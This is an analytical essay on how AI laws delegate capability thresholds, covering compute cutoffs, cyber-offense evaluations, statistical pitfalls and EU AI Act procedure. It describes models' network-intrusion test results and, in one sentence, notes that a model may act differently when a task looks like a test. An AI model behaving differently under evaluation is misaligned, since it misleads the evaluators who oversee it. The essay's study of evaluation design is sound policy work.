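# Delegating AI Capability Thresholds to Agencies and Standards Bodies

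## What does a law delegate when it leaves a capability threshold to others?

A capability threshold is a level of demonstrated ability at which legal duties begin to apply to an AI model. The duties might be to test the model further, to protect it from theft, to notify a regulator or to hold back its release. Laws on advanced AI are often based on the idea that only a few very capable models need this treatment, and they leave someone other than the legislature to work out which ones. This threshold setter may be a government agency, the European Commission, a committee of engineers, a private auditor or the company that built the model.

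Laws commonly set thresholds of this sort. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned after vetoing an AI safety bill, gives the example of American wage law, which exempts businesses with under $500,000 in annual revenue from record-keeping duties. It also notes that all such thresholds share a weakness, because most risks increase gradually and a threshold sets a cutoff at a single point. An accountant can find a business's revenue in its books, but there is no agreed unit for measuring the ability to do harm.

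The first AI laws mostly used compute thresholds as a stand-in for capability. These thresholds apply to models trained with more than a set number of arithmetic operations (FLOP), which is 10²⁵ in the EU AI Act and 10²⁶ in California. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) called this the most popular way to decide which models a law on frontier AI (the most capable general models) covers. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, explains the appeal. Very large training runs needed scarce chips and a lot of energy, so regulators could see who was doing them. Their results were also roughly predictable, and only a few rich companies could afford them. But developers then began to get large gains from "reasoning", extra computation when the model is used, which a count of training operations can miss. Better data and more efficient algorithms also make the count a less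 reliable measure of capability, as *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out, because they produce the same ability with fewer operations.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, conclude that compute should serve only as a first filter, and that capability should decide whether a model needs extra safety measures. In principle, they would prefer a risk threshold, which directly limits the likelihood and severity of harm. In US aviation, for example, failures that prevent safe flight and landing should occur at most once in a billion flight-hours. Nobody can yet estimate the risk from an AI model with anything like that confidence, so the compromise is to use capability, which is easier to measure than risk and more closely related to the danger than compute is.

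### Five decisions

Suppose legislators worry that AI will help people break into computer networks. To turn that worry into a legal trigger, someone has to decide which harm the law should prevent, which capability signals that harm, which test reveals the capability, what score meets the threshold, and whether a particular model has reached that score. A legislature can keep any of these decisions and delegate the rest.

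Legislatures tend to define the harm themselves. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both target catastrophes that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Legislators could have chosen other definitions. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and foreign rules by the think tank CSIS, notes that S.B. 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed, set the damage at $500 million, and that the EU also counts violations of fundamental rights and harm to the environment. OpenAI's internal policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, reserves the term "severe harm" for thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

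Nobody can work out from a number of deaths what a model must be able to do before it is dangerous. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the leading companies' answers and finds that they differ. Google DeepMind defines its threshold by the outcome, "additional expected harm at severe scale", while OpenAI defines its threshold by what the model can do. A model reaches OpenAI's top level, Critical, if it can, with no human help, find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working code to exploit them (zero-day exploits), or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. Anthropic had left its own cyber threshold undetermined and dropped the category in February 2026.

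OpenAI's two frameworks suggest that a law which fixes only the level of harm does little to fix the capability threshold. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to satisfy Californian law and the EU's code of practice, uses the statutory harm of 50 deaths or $1 billion. The dollar figure in the *Preparedness Framework* differs by a factor of a hundred or more, yet its Critical tier for cyber capability has the same wording as the top cyber tier in the *Frontier Governance Framework*.

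Anterola and colleagues try to connect the two by calculation. For each route of attack, they estimate expected annual harm by multiplying the number of attempts per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the harm per success. The harm AI adds is the difference between expected harm with and without the model, summed over all routes. In an invented example, a thousand attempts a year with a 1% success rate and $10 million of harm per success give an expected harm of $100 million, and a model that raises the success rate to 3% adds another $200 million. Using their own inputs, anchored to an estimate of $500 billion a year in global cybercrime damage, they find that keeping the added harm below $1 billion would mean cutting exposure to about 1.5% of what open public access allows. They acknowledge that most of these inputs are illustrative guesses and that they are comparing an annual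 total with a statutory figure for a single incident.

A law that leaves the threshold to others also leaves them the choice of test. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, built a simulated attack on a company network called The Last Ones, which takes 32 steps. In April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI has since built harder simulations. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes one with stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. With their safeguards switched off, both Astra models, made by OpenAI, solved Zero Energy in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside evaluator Irregular, reports results on a different set of challenges. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 39% of the Hard challenges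 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 17%, but neither solved any in the Elite class. If the legal threshold were solving one Hard challenge, both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol would meet it. Neither would meet it if it were solving an Elite challenge, and only GPT-6 Astra would if it were solving Zero Energy.

For the passing score, Anterola and colleagues propose that extra safeguards begin once a model completes the whole of The Last Ones at a rate distinguishable from zero, with a fixed budget of 100 million tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes). They measure this by the lower end of a Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard range of uncertainty for a proportion. Two successes in ten attempts, for example, give a range of about 3% to 56%. The lower end rises above zero as soon as one attempt succeeds, so a single success triggers the safeguards, and the permitted number of attempts becomes part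 of the threshold. The researchers justify the rule by the jump from no completions before 2026 to some in that year. Although theirs is the most explicit attempt to derive a score from harm, they add that the rule would stand even if their harm figures changed, which means the score does not depend on those figures.

Last, someone must decide whether a given model has reached the threshold. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its upcoming model, Astra, had reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, concluded that it had. The evidence included a perfect score on a public benchmark, results on a new set of 20 serious flaws, and expert-led trials in which the model broke out of a hardened browser. OpenAI did not name a score below which it would have found that Astra was not Critical. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* refers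 to performance levels set in advance but gives no figures for them in the cyber tiers, and it leaves the final decision to a "holistic judgment". Such discretion can benefit the public. Here OpenAI decided against its own commercial interest and delayed parts of the model's development and release. But outsiders cannot check how close Astra was to the threshold, or whether the same evidence would lead to the same finding next time.

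### Who can receive these decisions

The possible delegates differ in how far they stand from the elected legislature. In order of distance:

1. An agency rule. The legislature instructs a government agency to set the threshold by regulation. In the United States this usually means notice-and-comment rulemaking, in which the agency publishes a proposal, takes public comments and gives reasons for the final rule.
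2. An EU delegated act. The European Commission supplements or amends non-essential parts of a law, and the European Parliament or the Council can object.
3. A code of practice. Under the EU AI Act this is a voluntary document that developers can follow to show they meet their duties. CSIS calls the arrangement "coregulatory": legislators worded the duties broadly because the technology was young and left the detail to the code.
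4. A standards body, whose technical committees write specifications. In the EU a harmonised standard is one that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request. Once the Official Journal cites it, a company that follows it enjoys a presumption of conformity with the law.
5. A licensed private auditor. Several US bills call this an independent verification organisation (IVO): the government licenses it and it assesses AI developers. The idea descends from "regulatory markets", a 2023 proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark in which private regulators compete to meet goals that the government sets.
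6. The developer's own framework. The company writes its own thresholds and publishes them, and the law holds it to what it wrote. California penalises a developer only for departing from its own framework, as Anterola and colleagues note, and has no shared minimum.

Real schemes mix these. An IVO, for example, may review a framework that the developer drafted and make the final decision on the thresholds in it.

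### Why delegate, and why not just write a number down

The obvious reason to delegate a threshold is that capability tests can go out of date quickly, while legislatures are slow to amend statutes. Cybench, a hacking benchmark from 2024, is now useless for setting a threshold because the best models solve about 93% of it. Within 2026, The Last Ones went from being unsolved to being replaced as AISI's hardest cyber range. A legislature that had written either test into a statute would now have to amend that statute.

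The second reason is expertise. Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, makes this case for the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that would license IVOs. He argues that private verifiers could recruit former AI company engineers, people from insurance and staff of the world's AI safety institutes, and that the prospect of losing a licence or a client would keep them careful. It is plausible that they would have the skill, but that doesn't show they would be strict, since the developer would pick and pay its own auditor.

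Some tests also have to stay secret. A published test of weapons knowledge would show people what to learn, and once test questions circulate, a model may have been trained on the answers. OpenAI built its fresh set of flaws for the second reason. The US government has gone furthest in keeping tests secret, with Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order requires a classified process for measuring the hacking ability of AI models and has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models meet the threshold. Developers take part voluntarily. A legislature could not debate classified scores in open session.

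Delegation also spares politicians blame, a reason that bill sponsors do not advertise. Koessler and colleagues observe that a company releasing a model could be accepting, say, a 0.01% increase in the risk that someone acquires a biological weapon. Every threshold implies a figure like that and a judgment about how much benefit would justify it. A legislator who votes to prevent "catastrophic risk" and leaves the threshold to others does not have to name the figure.

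These advantages have drawbacks. A threshold that can change quickly can also change without a vote, and outsiders cannot contest a test they are not allowed to see. Anterola and colleagues argue that when companies rely on their own private tests, third parties cannot tell whether a model has crossed a threshold or compare thresholds across companies, and each company feels pressure to match the laxest one.

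The alternative is to fix a number in the statute. Everyone can read it, it binds all developers equally, and elected legislators voted for it. In practice, statutes have set the threshold in compute, sometimes combined with revenue. SB 53 puts its heavier duties on developers whose models exceed 10²⁶ operations and whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. The choice of exponent greatly affects how many models exceed the threshold. According to CSIS, public estimates in May 2026 put three models above 10²⁶ operations and around fifteen more between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. Newsom objected that S.B. 1047, by targeting the largest and most expensive models, could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller models might turn out to be as dangerous.

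Some proposals delegate only part of the threshold decision. An early version of SB 53 would have had California's attorney general report on dangerous developers below the threshold, but covering them would have required a new statute. CSIS describes this approach as slower than the EU's method of direct designation but more democratic. The FRONTIER Act would let an official raise its compute threshold but never lower it, and King objects that more efficient training may call for a lower one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as any AI that performs no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of capability benchmarks. That definition would stay current as AI improves, but whoever chose the benchmarks and maintained the ranking would in effect set the threshold.

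Critics of delegation raise four objections. The first is constitutional. Congress must give an agency an intelligible principle to guide it, and the private nondelegation doctrine forbids private bodies to hold governmental power without supervision by a public authority. The second concerns the courts. Until 2024, American judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, a rule known as Chevron deference. The Supreme Court then overruled it, so an agency that reads "dangerous capability" broadly has less protection when a developer sues. The third is regulatory capture, in which public decisions come to serve the interests of those they are meant to regulate. This risk is easy to see in AI, where CSIS found that largely the same few companies advise governments everywhere. The fourth is legitimacy, because how much danger the public should bear is only partly a technical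 question. Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate actors to set limits on risk, while some of the proposals surveyed in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) would involve the public directly, for instance through panels that represent different groups.

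## How much policy is decided in designing the test?

A legislature that delegates the choice of a test and a passing score can give away political decisions without realizing it, because the choice looks like engineering. Two careful testers can examine the same model, make no mistakes and still disagree about whether a law covers it. Much of the disagreement comes from elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, attempts and effort that a tester uses to bring out what a model can do. The rest comes from chance and from how each tester handles unclear results.

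### The number of attempts

Imagine a statute that covers any model "capable of" breaking into a certain kind of company network, and a model that manages it 5% of the time. If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts don't affect one another, then the chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of at least one success is therefore 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. For this model, that gives:

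| Attempts (k) | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 14 | 51% |
| 50 | 92% |

If a tester takes "capable of" to mean "more likely than not to succeed", the model would be exempt with a limit of 13 attempts and covered with a limit of 14. The word "capable" gives no reason to prefer either number. The statute has no definite meaning until someone sets k, the number of attempts allowed, and whoever sets it decides whether the law covers this model.

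Under the single-success rule that Anterola and colleagues propose, this model would have a 60% chance of not triggering extra safeguards in ten attempts and an 8% chance in fifty.

Developers already choose how many attempts to count when they publish results. Simon Willison, a software developer, noted in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.2% "within four attempts" on a test of reverse engineering (working out what a program does from its compiled code). If every attempt had the same chance of success, a model could get that score while succeeding about 70% of the time on a single attempt. A rule that applied to models scoring at least 90% would then cover that model only if the test allowed more than one attempt.

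The formula is only a rough guide, because tasks differ in difficulty. If a model succeeds 10% of the time on half the tasks and never on the other half, its average is still 5%, but after 50 attempts at each task it will have solved just under half of them, while the formula gives 92%. But an attacker who learns from failed attempts would do better than the formula predicts. Testers therefore have to run the repeated attempts rather than calculate the result from a single-attempt average.

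### Small samples and the cost of being wrong

Now suppose a law sets a clear passing score and covers any model that can solve at least 50% of tasks of a certain kind. A model solves 12 out of 20, or 60%. Those 20 tasks are only a sample of all tasks of that kind, and the Wilson method, a common way to calculate a range of uncertainty, gives a 95% interval of about 39% to 78%. The result therefore doesn't show whether the model is above or below 50%. With 60 successes in 100 tasks, the interval would be about 50.2% to 69%, barely enough to conclude that the model is above 50%.

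Real evaluations are often this small. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones six times in ten, compared with three for the earlier version. This apparent doubling of ability could be due to chance. If both versions had a true success rate of 45%, a gap of three or more would occur about a quarter of the time. Irregular used a much larger set of 226 challenges, of which GPT-6 Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. The intervals are roughly 32% to 45% for Astra and 11% to 20% for Sol, so there is little doubt that Astra is better. But even 226 challenges would not establish whether Astra's true success rate was above or below a 40% threshold.

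More tasks would help, but good ones take a long time to make. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Threshold setters will often have to decide on limited evidence, and they need a rule for doubtful cases.

The right rule depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If the law wrongly includes a model, its developer pays for unnecessary audits and security, customers wait, and network defenders go without a tool that could have found flaws in their systems before attackers did. If the law wrongly misses a model, criminals may get a dangerous tool with no special safeguards. The first mistake is usually easier to correct, since a regulator can retest a model and lift the duties, while nobody can recall a model once its weights (the numbers that make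 it work) are public.

If wrongly including a model costs F, wrongly leaving it out costs M, and q is the chance that it is above the threshold, then including it has an expected cost of (1 − q) × F and leaving it out has an expected cost of q × M. Including it is cheaper whenever q is greater than F / (F + M). If a needless delay costs $100 million and a missed model does $900 million of damage (both figures are invented), the law should include any model with more than a 10% chance of being above the threshold.

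This can be turned into a passing score for the 20-task test. The table below assumes that every true success rate from 0 to 100% was equally likely before the test.

| Relative cost of the two mistakes | Chance needed to include the model | Lowest score that includes it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing a model costs nine times as much | Over 10% | 8 out of 20 |
| The costs are equal | Over 50% | 11 out of 20 |
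| Wrongly including a model costs nine times as much | Over 90% | 13 out of 20 |

The model that solved 12 tasks has about an 81% chance of being above the 50% threshold. The law would cover it in the first two cases and exempt it in the third, even though the tasks, answers and statute are the same. The disagreement is about how much a missed model matters compared with a needless delay, so better statistics would not resolve it.

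OpenAI in effect chose caution in its August announcement about Astra. A developer that waited for proof could have seen the same preliminary evidence and carried on.

### The software around the model

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. It would make an odd legal threshold because it measures general problem-solving and not danger, but it illustrates how much a score can depend on the test setup. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs it, publishes scores for the same model in two setups. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, quotes its November results for GPT-6.2 Astra, which were 100% in a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% in the standard one. If a statute had set the threshold at 80% without specifying the setup, it would have covered GPT-6.2 Astra under the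 first setup but not the second.

The difference lies in the harness, which The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes as the software around a model that controls its tools, what it retains between requests and how it handles a long history. In the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it selects. The adapted harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations.

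OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how much these details had held back an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI's researchers kept the reasoning and condensed old material instead of deleting it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

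Testers also choose how much reasoning effort a model uses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for the earlier GPT-6 Astra at six levels of effort. Across those levels, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% in the adapted harness and between 17.5% and 62.7% in the standard one. An 80% threshold would therefore cover the model in the adapted harness and exempt it in the standard one, whatever the level of effort. With a 50% threshold, effort would also matter in the standard harness, where the model would be covered at the three highest levels and exempt at the other three.

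ARC Prize keeps both harnesses because the standard one compares models on equal terms, while the adapted one measures how well a model performs with the features its developer built for it. A law could reasonably use either. Equal terms are fairer to competing companies, but an attacker will use whatever software works best. For a law about dangerous capabilities, I find the point about attackers hard to dismiss.

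The best available software also keeps improving. Claude Opus 5 had a listed score of 30.16% on ARC-AGI-3, but the makers of Strands Agents, an open-source harness, got 99.95% from it. A model below a legal threshold at release could therefore cross it months later because outsiders wrote better software for it. Someone has to decide whether the developer must then test it again.

Commercial incentives also affect the choice of harness. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the 99.9% score from the adapted harness, since high scores attract customers. If the same score brought legal duties, a developer would have a reason to argue for the standard harness.

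The choice of tasks can move a score even further. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark, but 39.0% on a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Old tasks can inflate a model's score if they appeared in its training data. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that ARC Prize reports leading scores only on hidden tasks for this reason. The new vulnerabilities may also be harder. An 80% threshold on "ExploitBench" would cover the model or exempt it, depending on which version the threshold setter meant.

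### The conditions of the test

Even a perfect score needs interpretation. GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. By the Clopper–Pearson method, 12 successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 74%. Because all 12 runs targeted the same network, they also give no direct estimate of how many other networks the model could break into.

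Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes the test conditions. The models had their safeguards off, and the network had automated security controls but no security team watching it or responding. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no login credentials, but they started roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a first foothold.

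Each of these conditions made the task easier than attacking a well-defended company with the public version of the model. The lack of internet access made it harder. The network was smaller than most corporate networks, which had mixed effects because there were fewer ways in but less to search. AISI describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". Any such result is harder to interpret if the task looked like a test to the model, because the model may behave differently when a task looks real.

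AISI notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might also have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. A spending limit can also determine which of the successful models pass. Constantin gives a median cost per solution of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. If the rules had stopped every run at $200, GPT-6.2 Astra would still have solved the network in at least half its runs, but GPT-6 Astra would have solved it in fewer than half. With a passing score of 50%, the law would have covered only the newer model.

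AISI concluded that its results support OpenAI's Critical rating, which depends on attacks against "hardened" targets. Zero Energy can reasonably be called hardened, because AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. But someone who thinks a hardened network must have people defending it could accept all of AISI's measurements and still reject the conclusion. In the next version, AISI plans to separately test attacks that start outside the network and attacks that start from an existing foothold. That will show how much the extra access helped, but whoever sets the threshold will still have to choose which starting point counts.

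### Measurements and judgements

Once someone has fixed the tasks, harness, budget and starting access, the model's success rate is a matter of fact. So are the cost of a run and the effect of keeping the model's reasoning. Experts can get these wrong, but other experts can find the mistakes by repeating the test.

How many attempts a test should allow is partly a factual question, because researchers can study what an attack costs and whether a failed attempt alerts the victim. At $168 an attempt, $10,000 pays for 59 attempts, which would give a model with a 5% success rate about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. If victims notice the first failure and shut the attacker out, the realistic number of attempts is closer to one. But experiments cannot establish whether the law should guard against a criminal with $10,000 or a government with $10 million, because that is a judgement about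 which risks the public should bear.

Safeguards raise a similar problem. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards than the version AISI tested. Testers can measure how often people get around safeguards, but whether a law should give a developer credit for them depends on what the law is meant to prevent. Safeguards matter a great deal if the concern is misuse by ordinary customers, and much less if the concern is theft of the model, because a thief may be able to remove them.

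Weighing the harm of delaying a safe model against the harm of releasing a dangerous one is mostly a matter of judgement. Economists can estimate the cost of a delay and the damage from an attack, but those estimates don't determine how much risk to the public is acceptable for the sake of a company's revenue. The usual 95% confidence level is a scientific convention, and legislators have no particular reason to adopt it for tests of catastrophic risk.

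A legislature could write these judgements into a statute without naming a test. For example, it could tell the threshold setter to assume an attacker with $10,000, the best available harness and a model without safeguards, and to include any model if there is more than a 10% chance that it can succeed in over half its attempts within that budget. Engineers could then replace the tasks every few months without having to reconsider how much risk is acceptable. If the statute refers only to what a model is "capable of", the engineers also have to decide how much risk is acceptable, whether or not they are the right people to do so.

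## Who can change the threshold under the EU AI Act?

The EU AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, its category for the most capable general models. Developers must test these models, reduce the risks they find, secure the models and report serious incidents. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, created this category and gave it a compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations. They also empowered the European Commission, the EU's executive, to change that number. The Commission can affect which models the Act covers in several other ways, some of which attract much less attention.

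| Change | Who decides | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Raise or lower 10²⁵, or add capability tests | Commission, by delegated act | Parliament or Council |
| Change the criteria for designating models | Commission, by delegated act | Parliament or Council |
| Designate one model below the threshold | Commission, by decision | EU courts, if the developer sues |
| Exempt one model above the threshold | Commission, by decision | Nobody has a veto |
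| Change how developers count operations | Commission, by guidelines | Nobody has a veto, but the guidelines don't bind courts |
| Redefine "high-impact capabilities" | Parliament and Council, on a Commission proposal | Parliament or Council |

### A moving concept and a fixed number

Under *Article 51*, a model enters the category if it has "high impact capabilities", as evaluated with suitable technical tools, or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. *Recital 111*, in the Act's preamble, defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" the ones recorded in the most advanced models.

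This definition compares models with one another and doesn't mention a level of danger. Suppose a model released in 2028 can break into computer networks about as well as the best models of 2026. It would be just as useful to a criminal as those models were, but it might not legally have high-impact capabilities, because much better models could exist by then. The European Commission ties systemic risk to the most advanced models "at any given point in time", or to others with an equivalent impact. The reference to impact might let the Commission keep treating the 2028 model as a systemic risk.

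Article 51(2) presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has high-impact capabilities, and that threshold stays the same until someone changes it, even as leading models advance. In principle, a model below the threshold could qualify on its test results. But the Act doesn't specify a test or a passing score, and Caputo predicted that the threshold would therefore act as the real cutoff. The European Commission's approach supports this prediction. In its answers to common questions, it says it doesn't expect developers to notify it of models below 10²⁵, or to meet the extra duties for them, unless it has designated the model.

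Under Article 51(3), the Commission "shall adopt" delegated acts to amend "the thresholds listed in paragraphs 1 and 2", and to supplement benchmarks and indicators, when this is necessary for the thresholds to reflect the state of the art. The wording is odd because paragraph 1 doesn't contain a number. Perhaps the reference is a drafting slip, and the only threshold to amend is the compute figure of 10²⁵ in paragraph 2. Or perhaps the Commission may add a number to paragraph 1, such as a score on a hacking test above which a model has high-impact capabilities. The preamble supports some power of this kind, since it calls for benchmarks to supplement the compute figure. It would be much harder to argue that the Commission may rewrite the concept of high-impact capabilities.

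In Parliament v Commission (C-286/14, 2016), the Court of Justice held that a power to "amend" a law lets the Commission change or repeal parts of it, while a power to "supplement" a law only lets it add detail within the law as it stands. So the Commission could replace the 10²⁵ threshold with another figure, but any benchmarks it adds have to fit the legislators' definition. A test of absolute danger would fit badly, because the definition compares a model with the most advanced ones, and a dangerous model could still lag far behind them.

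It is unclear whether an update should raise or lower the figure. Article 51(3) lists algorithmic improvements as one reason to change it. If better algorithms halved the computation needed for a given ability every year (an invented rate), an ability that took 10²⁵ operations in 2024 would take 2.5 × 10²⁴ in 2026, and the Commission would have to lower the figure to keep covering it. But developers also train their best models with more computation than before, so the Commission would have to raise the figure to cover only the most advanced models. The Act's definition supports raising it, though a legislator who mainly worries about what criminals can do with a model has reason to want it lowered.

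### Decisions about single models

Article 52 of the Act sets out the procedure for individual models. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. Large training runs need planning, so the Commission expects developers to estimate the computation before a run begins.

A developer can argue with its notification that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The model stays in the category, and the extra duties apply, unless and until the Commission accepts the argument.

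The Commission's 2025 guidelines explain how to make this case. A developer may offer evidence that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, which becomes easier as those models improve. It generally can't cite its safeguards, because in the Commission's view they can make a systemic risk acceptable but don't remove it. The EU therefore generally judges a model with its safeguards off.

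The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the compute threshold. It may do so on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise it on general-purpose models. The panel must give reasons for an alert, but the Commission can disagree.

Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria for designation, which include the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), the size or quality of the training data, the computation used, the kinds of input and output, benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools, and reach. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once it has at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union, so it could qualify partly because it is popular. Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) studied the reach criterion for the Commission in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach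 as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*. The Annex doesn't specify how much weight each criterion carries or what combination is enough, and the Commission can amend the list by delegated act.

After a designation, the developer must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment, and it must give detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission refuses, the developer must wait another six months before asking again. It can also challenge the designation in the EU courts.

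### What counts as an operation

The Commission's guidelines also cover which operations count, and so affect whether a model reaches the threshold. The Act's preamble includes all computation meant to improve a model before deployment, such as pre-training, generating synthetic data and fine-tuning. Under the guidelines, a developer must count the computation it used to generate synthetic training data, unless the data are publicly accessible, but need not count the computation used to train the model that generated the data.

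Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10²⁴ operations to train a model and another 3 × 10²⁴ to generate private training data for it. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁵, so the Act presumes systemic risk. If the developer had put the same data online for anyone to use, the count would be 8 × 10²⁴ and the presumption would not apply, even though the model would be identical. Extra computation when the model is used is not counted, so part of Caputo's objection about reasoning models still holds.

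The guidelines also determine when a company that modifies someone else's model takes on the legal duties for the modified model. As a rough test, the modification must use more than a third of the computation that trained the original. If the original took 6 × 10²⁵ operations, the limit would be 2 × 10²⁵, so a company could use 1.5 × 10²⁵ to modify it and normally not take on those duties. The Act would presume systemic risk if the company used the same amount to train a model from scratch. The Commission says that few modifications currently meet the one-third test and that it may revise its approach.

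The Commission treats every version that one developer derives from the same large pre-training run as a single model. Developers of models already on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so a later release derived from the same run as one of those models may also get this extension.

All of these rules change who has to comply, and neither Parliament nor the Council can veto them. A developer could argue in court that the Commission has misread the Act, but it would first have to risk a dispute with its regulator.

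### What Parliament and the Council can stop

Parliament and the Council can veto delegated acts. *Chapter XI* of the Act requires the Commission to consult experts from each member state before it adopts one, and to notify Parliament and the Council afterwards. Each has three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. If either objects, the delegated act doesn't enter into force. An objection needs a majority of all Parliament's members, including those absent, or a qualified majority of governments in the Council.

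Parliament or the Council can also revoke the Commission's power at any time, although delegated acts already in force would stay valid. The power lasts for five years from 1 August 2024, then renews automatically for another five unless either institution opposes the renewal at least three months before the first period ends.

These controls help an institution oppose a change, but not obtain one that the Commission won't make. Neither Parliament nor the Council can amend a delegated act or propose a different number through this procedure. They would have to pass new legislation, which in most cases only the Commission can propose.

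A lawsuit might force the Commission to update the compute threshold. Sweden sued the Commission for missing a deadline to define which chemicals in biocides count as hormone disruptors, and in 2015 the EU's General Court held that the Commission had broken the law (T-521/14). But Article 51(3) sets no deadline and requires an update only "when necessary", so anyone who sued over the threshold would first have to prove that an update was necessary.

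### Why the figure is still 10²⁵

In July 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. Experts including the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision and a way for developers to rebut the presumption. The Commission planned to brief governments that September and preferred to keep the question separate from its wider plan to simplify EU digital law.

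Between September 2024 and June 2025, the Joint Research Centre (2025), the Commission's science service, coordinated a pool of outside experts to work out when a model might pose systemic risk, and one of the resulting reports dealt with training-compute thresholds. Despite this advice, the Commission had not committed to updating the threshold by April 2026, when Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote that tens of models were likely to exceed it in the coming months. He saw a conflict between keeping the rules current and keeping them predictable. A company that plans a training run a year ahead wants to know which rules will apply when the run ends.

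According to public estimates reported by CSIS, about eighteen models were above the threshold in May 2026, and raising it to 10²⁶ would have removed the presumption from about five in six of them. The Commission may know of other models above the threshold from developers' notifications.

The European Parliament and Council could have changed the compute threshold themselves when they amended the Act through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), dated 8 July. The Commission's online edition marks the passages that the Omnibus changed, and none are in Articles 51 and 52. The Omnibus did amend Article 97, which contains the rules on delegation, but only to add other delegated powers, so the conditions for changing the threshold stayed the same.

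In late November 2026, the Commission's copy of Article 51 still set the threshold at 10²⁵. The Commission's published guidance on the Act mentions no delegated act changing that figure and no designated models. Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets, but the guidance mentions no published list.

The Commission has begun to enforce the duties that the threshold triggers. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand information and access to models, require developers to reduce risks, fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover and have a model withdrawn. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission says it prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and use its formal powers only if needed.

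The Office soon used those powers. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers. Recipients with systemic-risk models had to answer additional questions about their extra duties. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the requests did not go to every developer. The Commission did not name the recipients.

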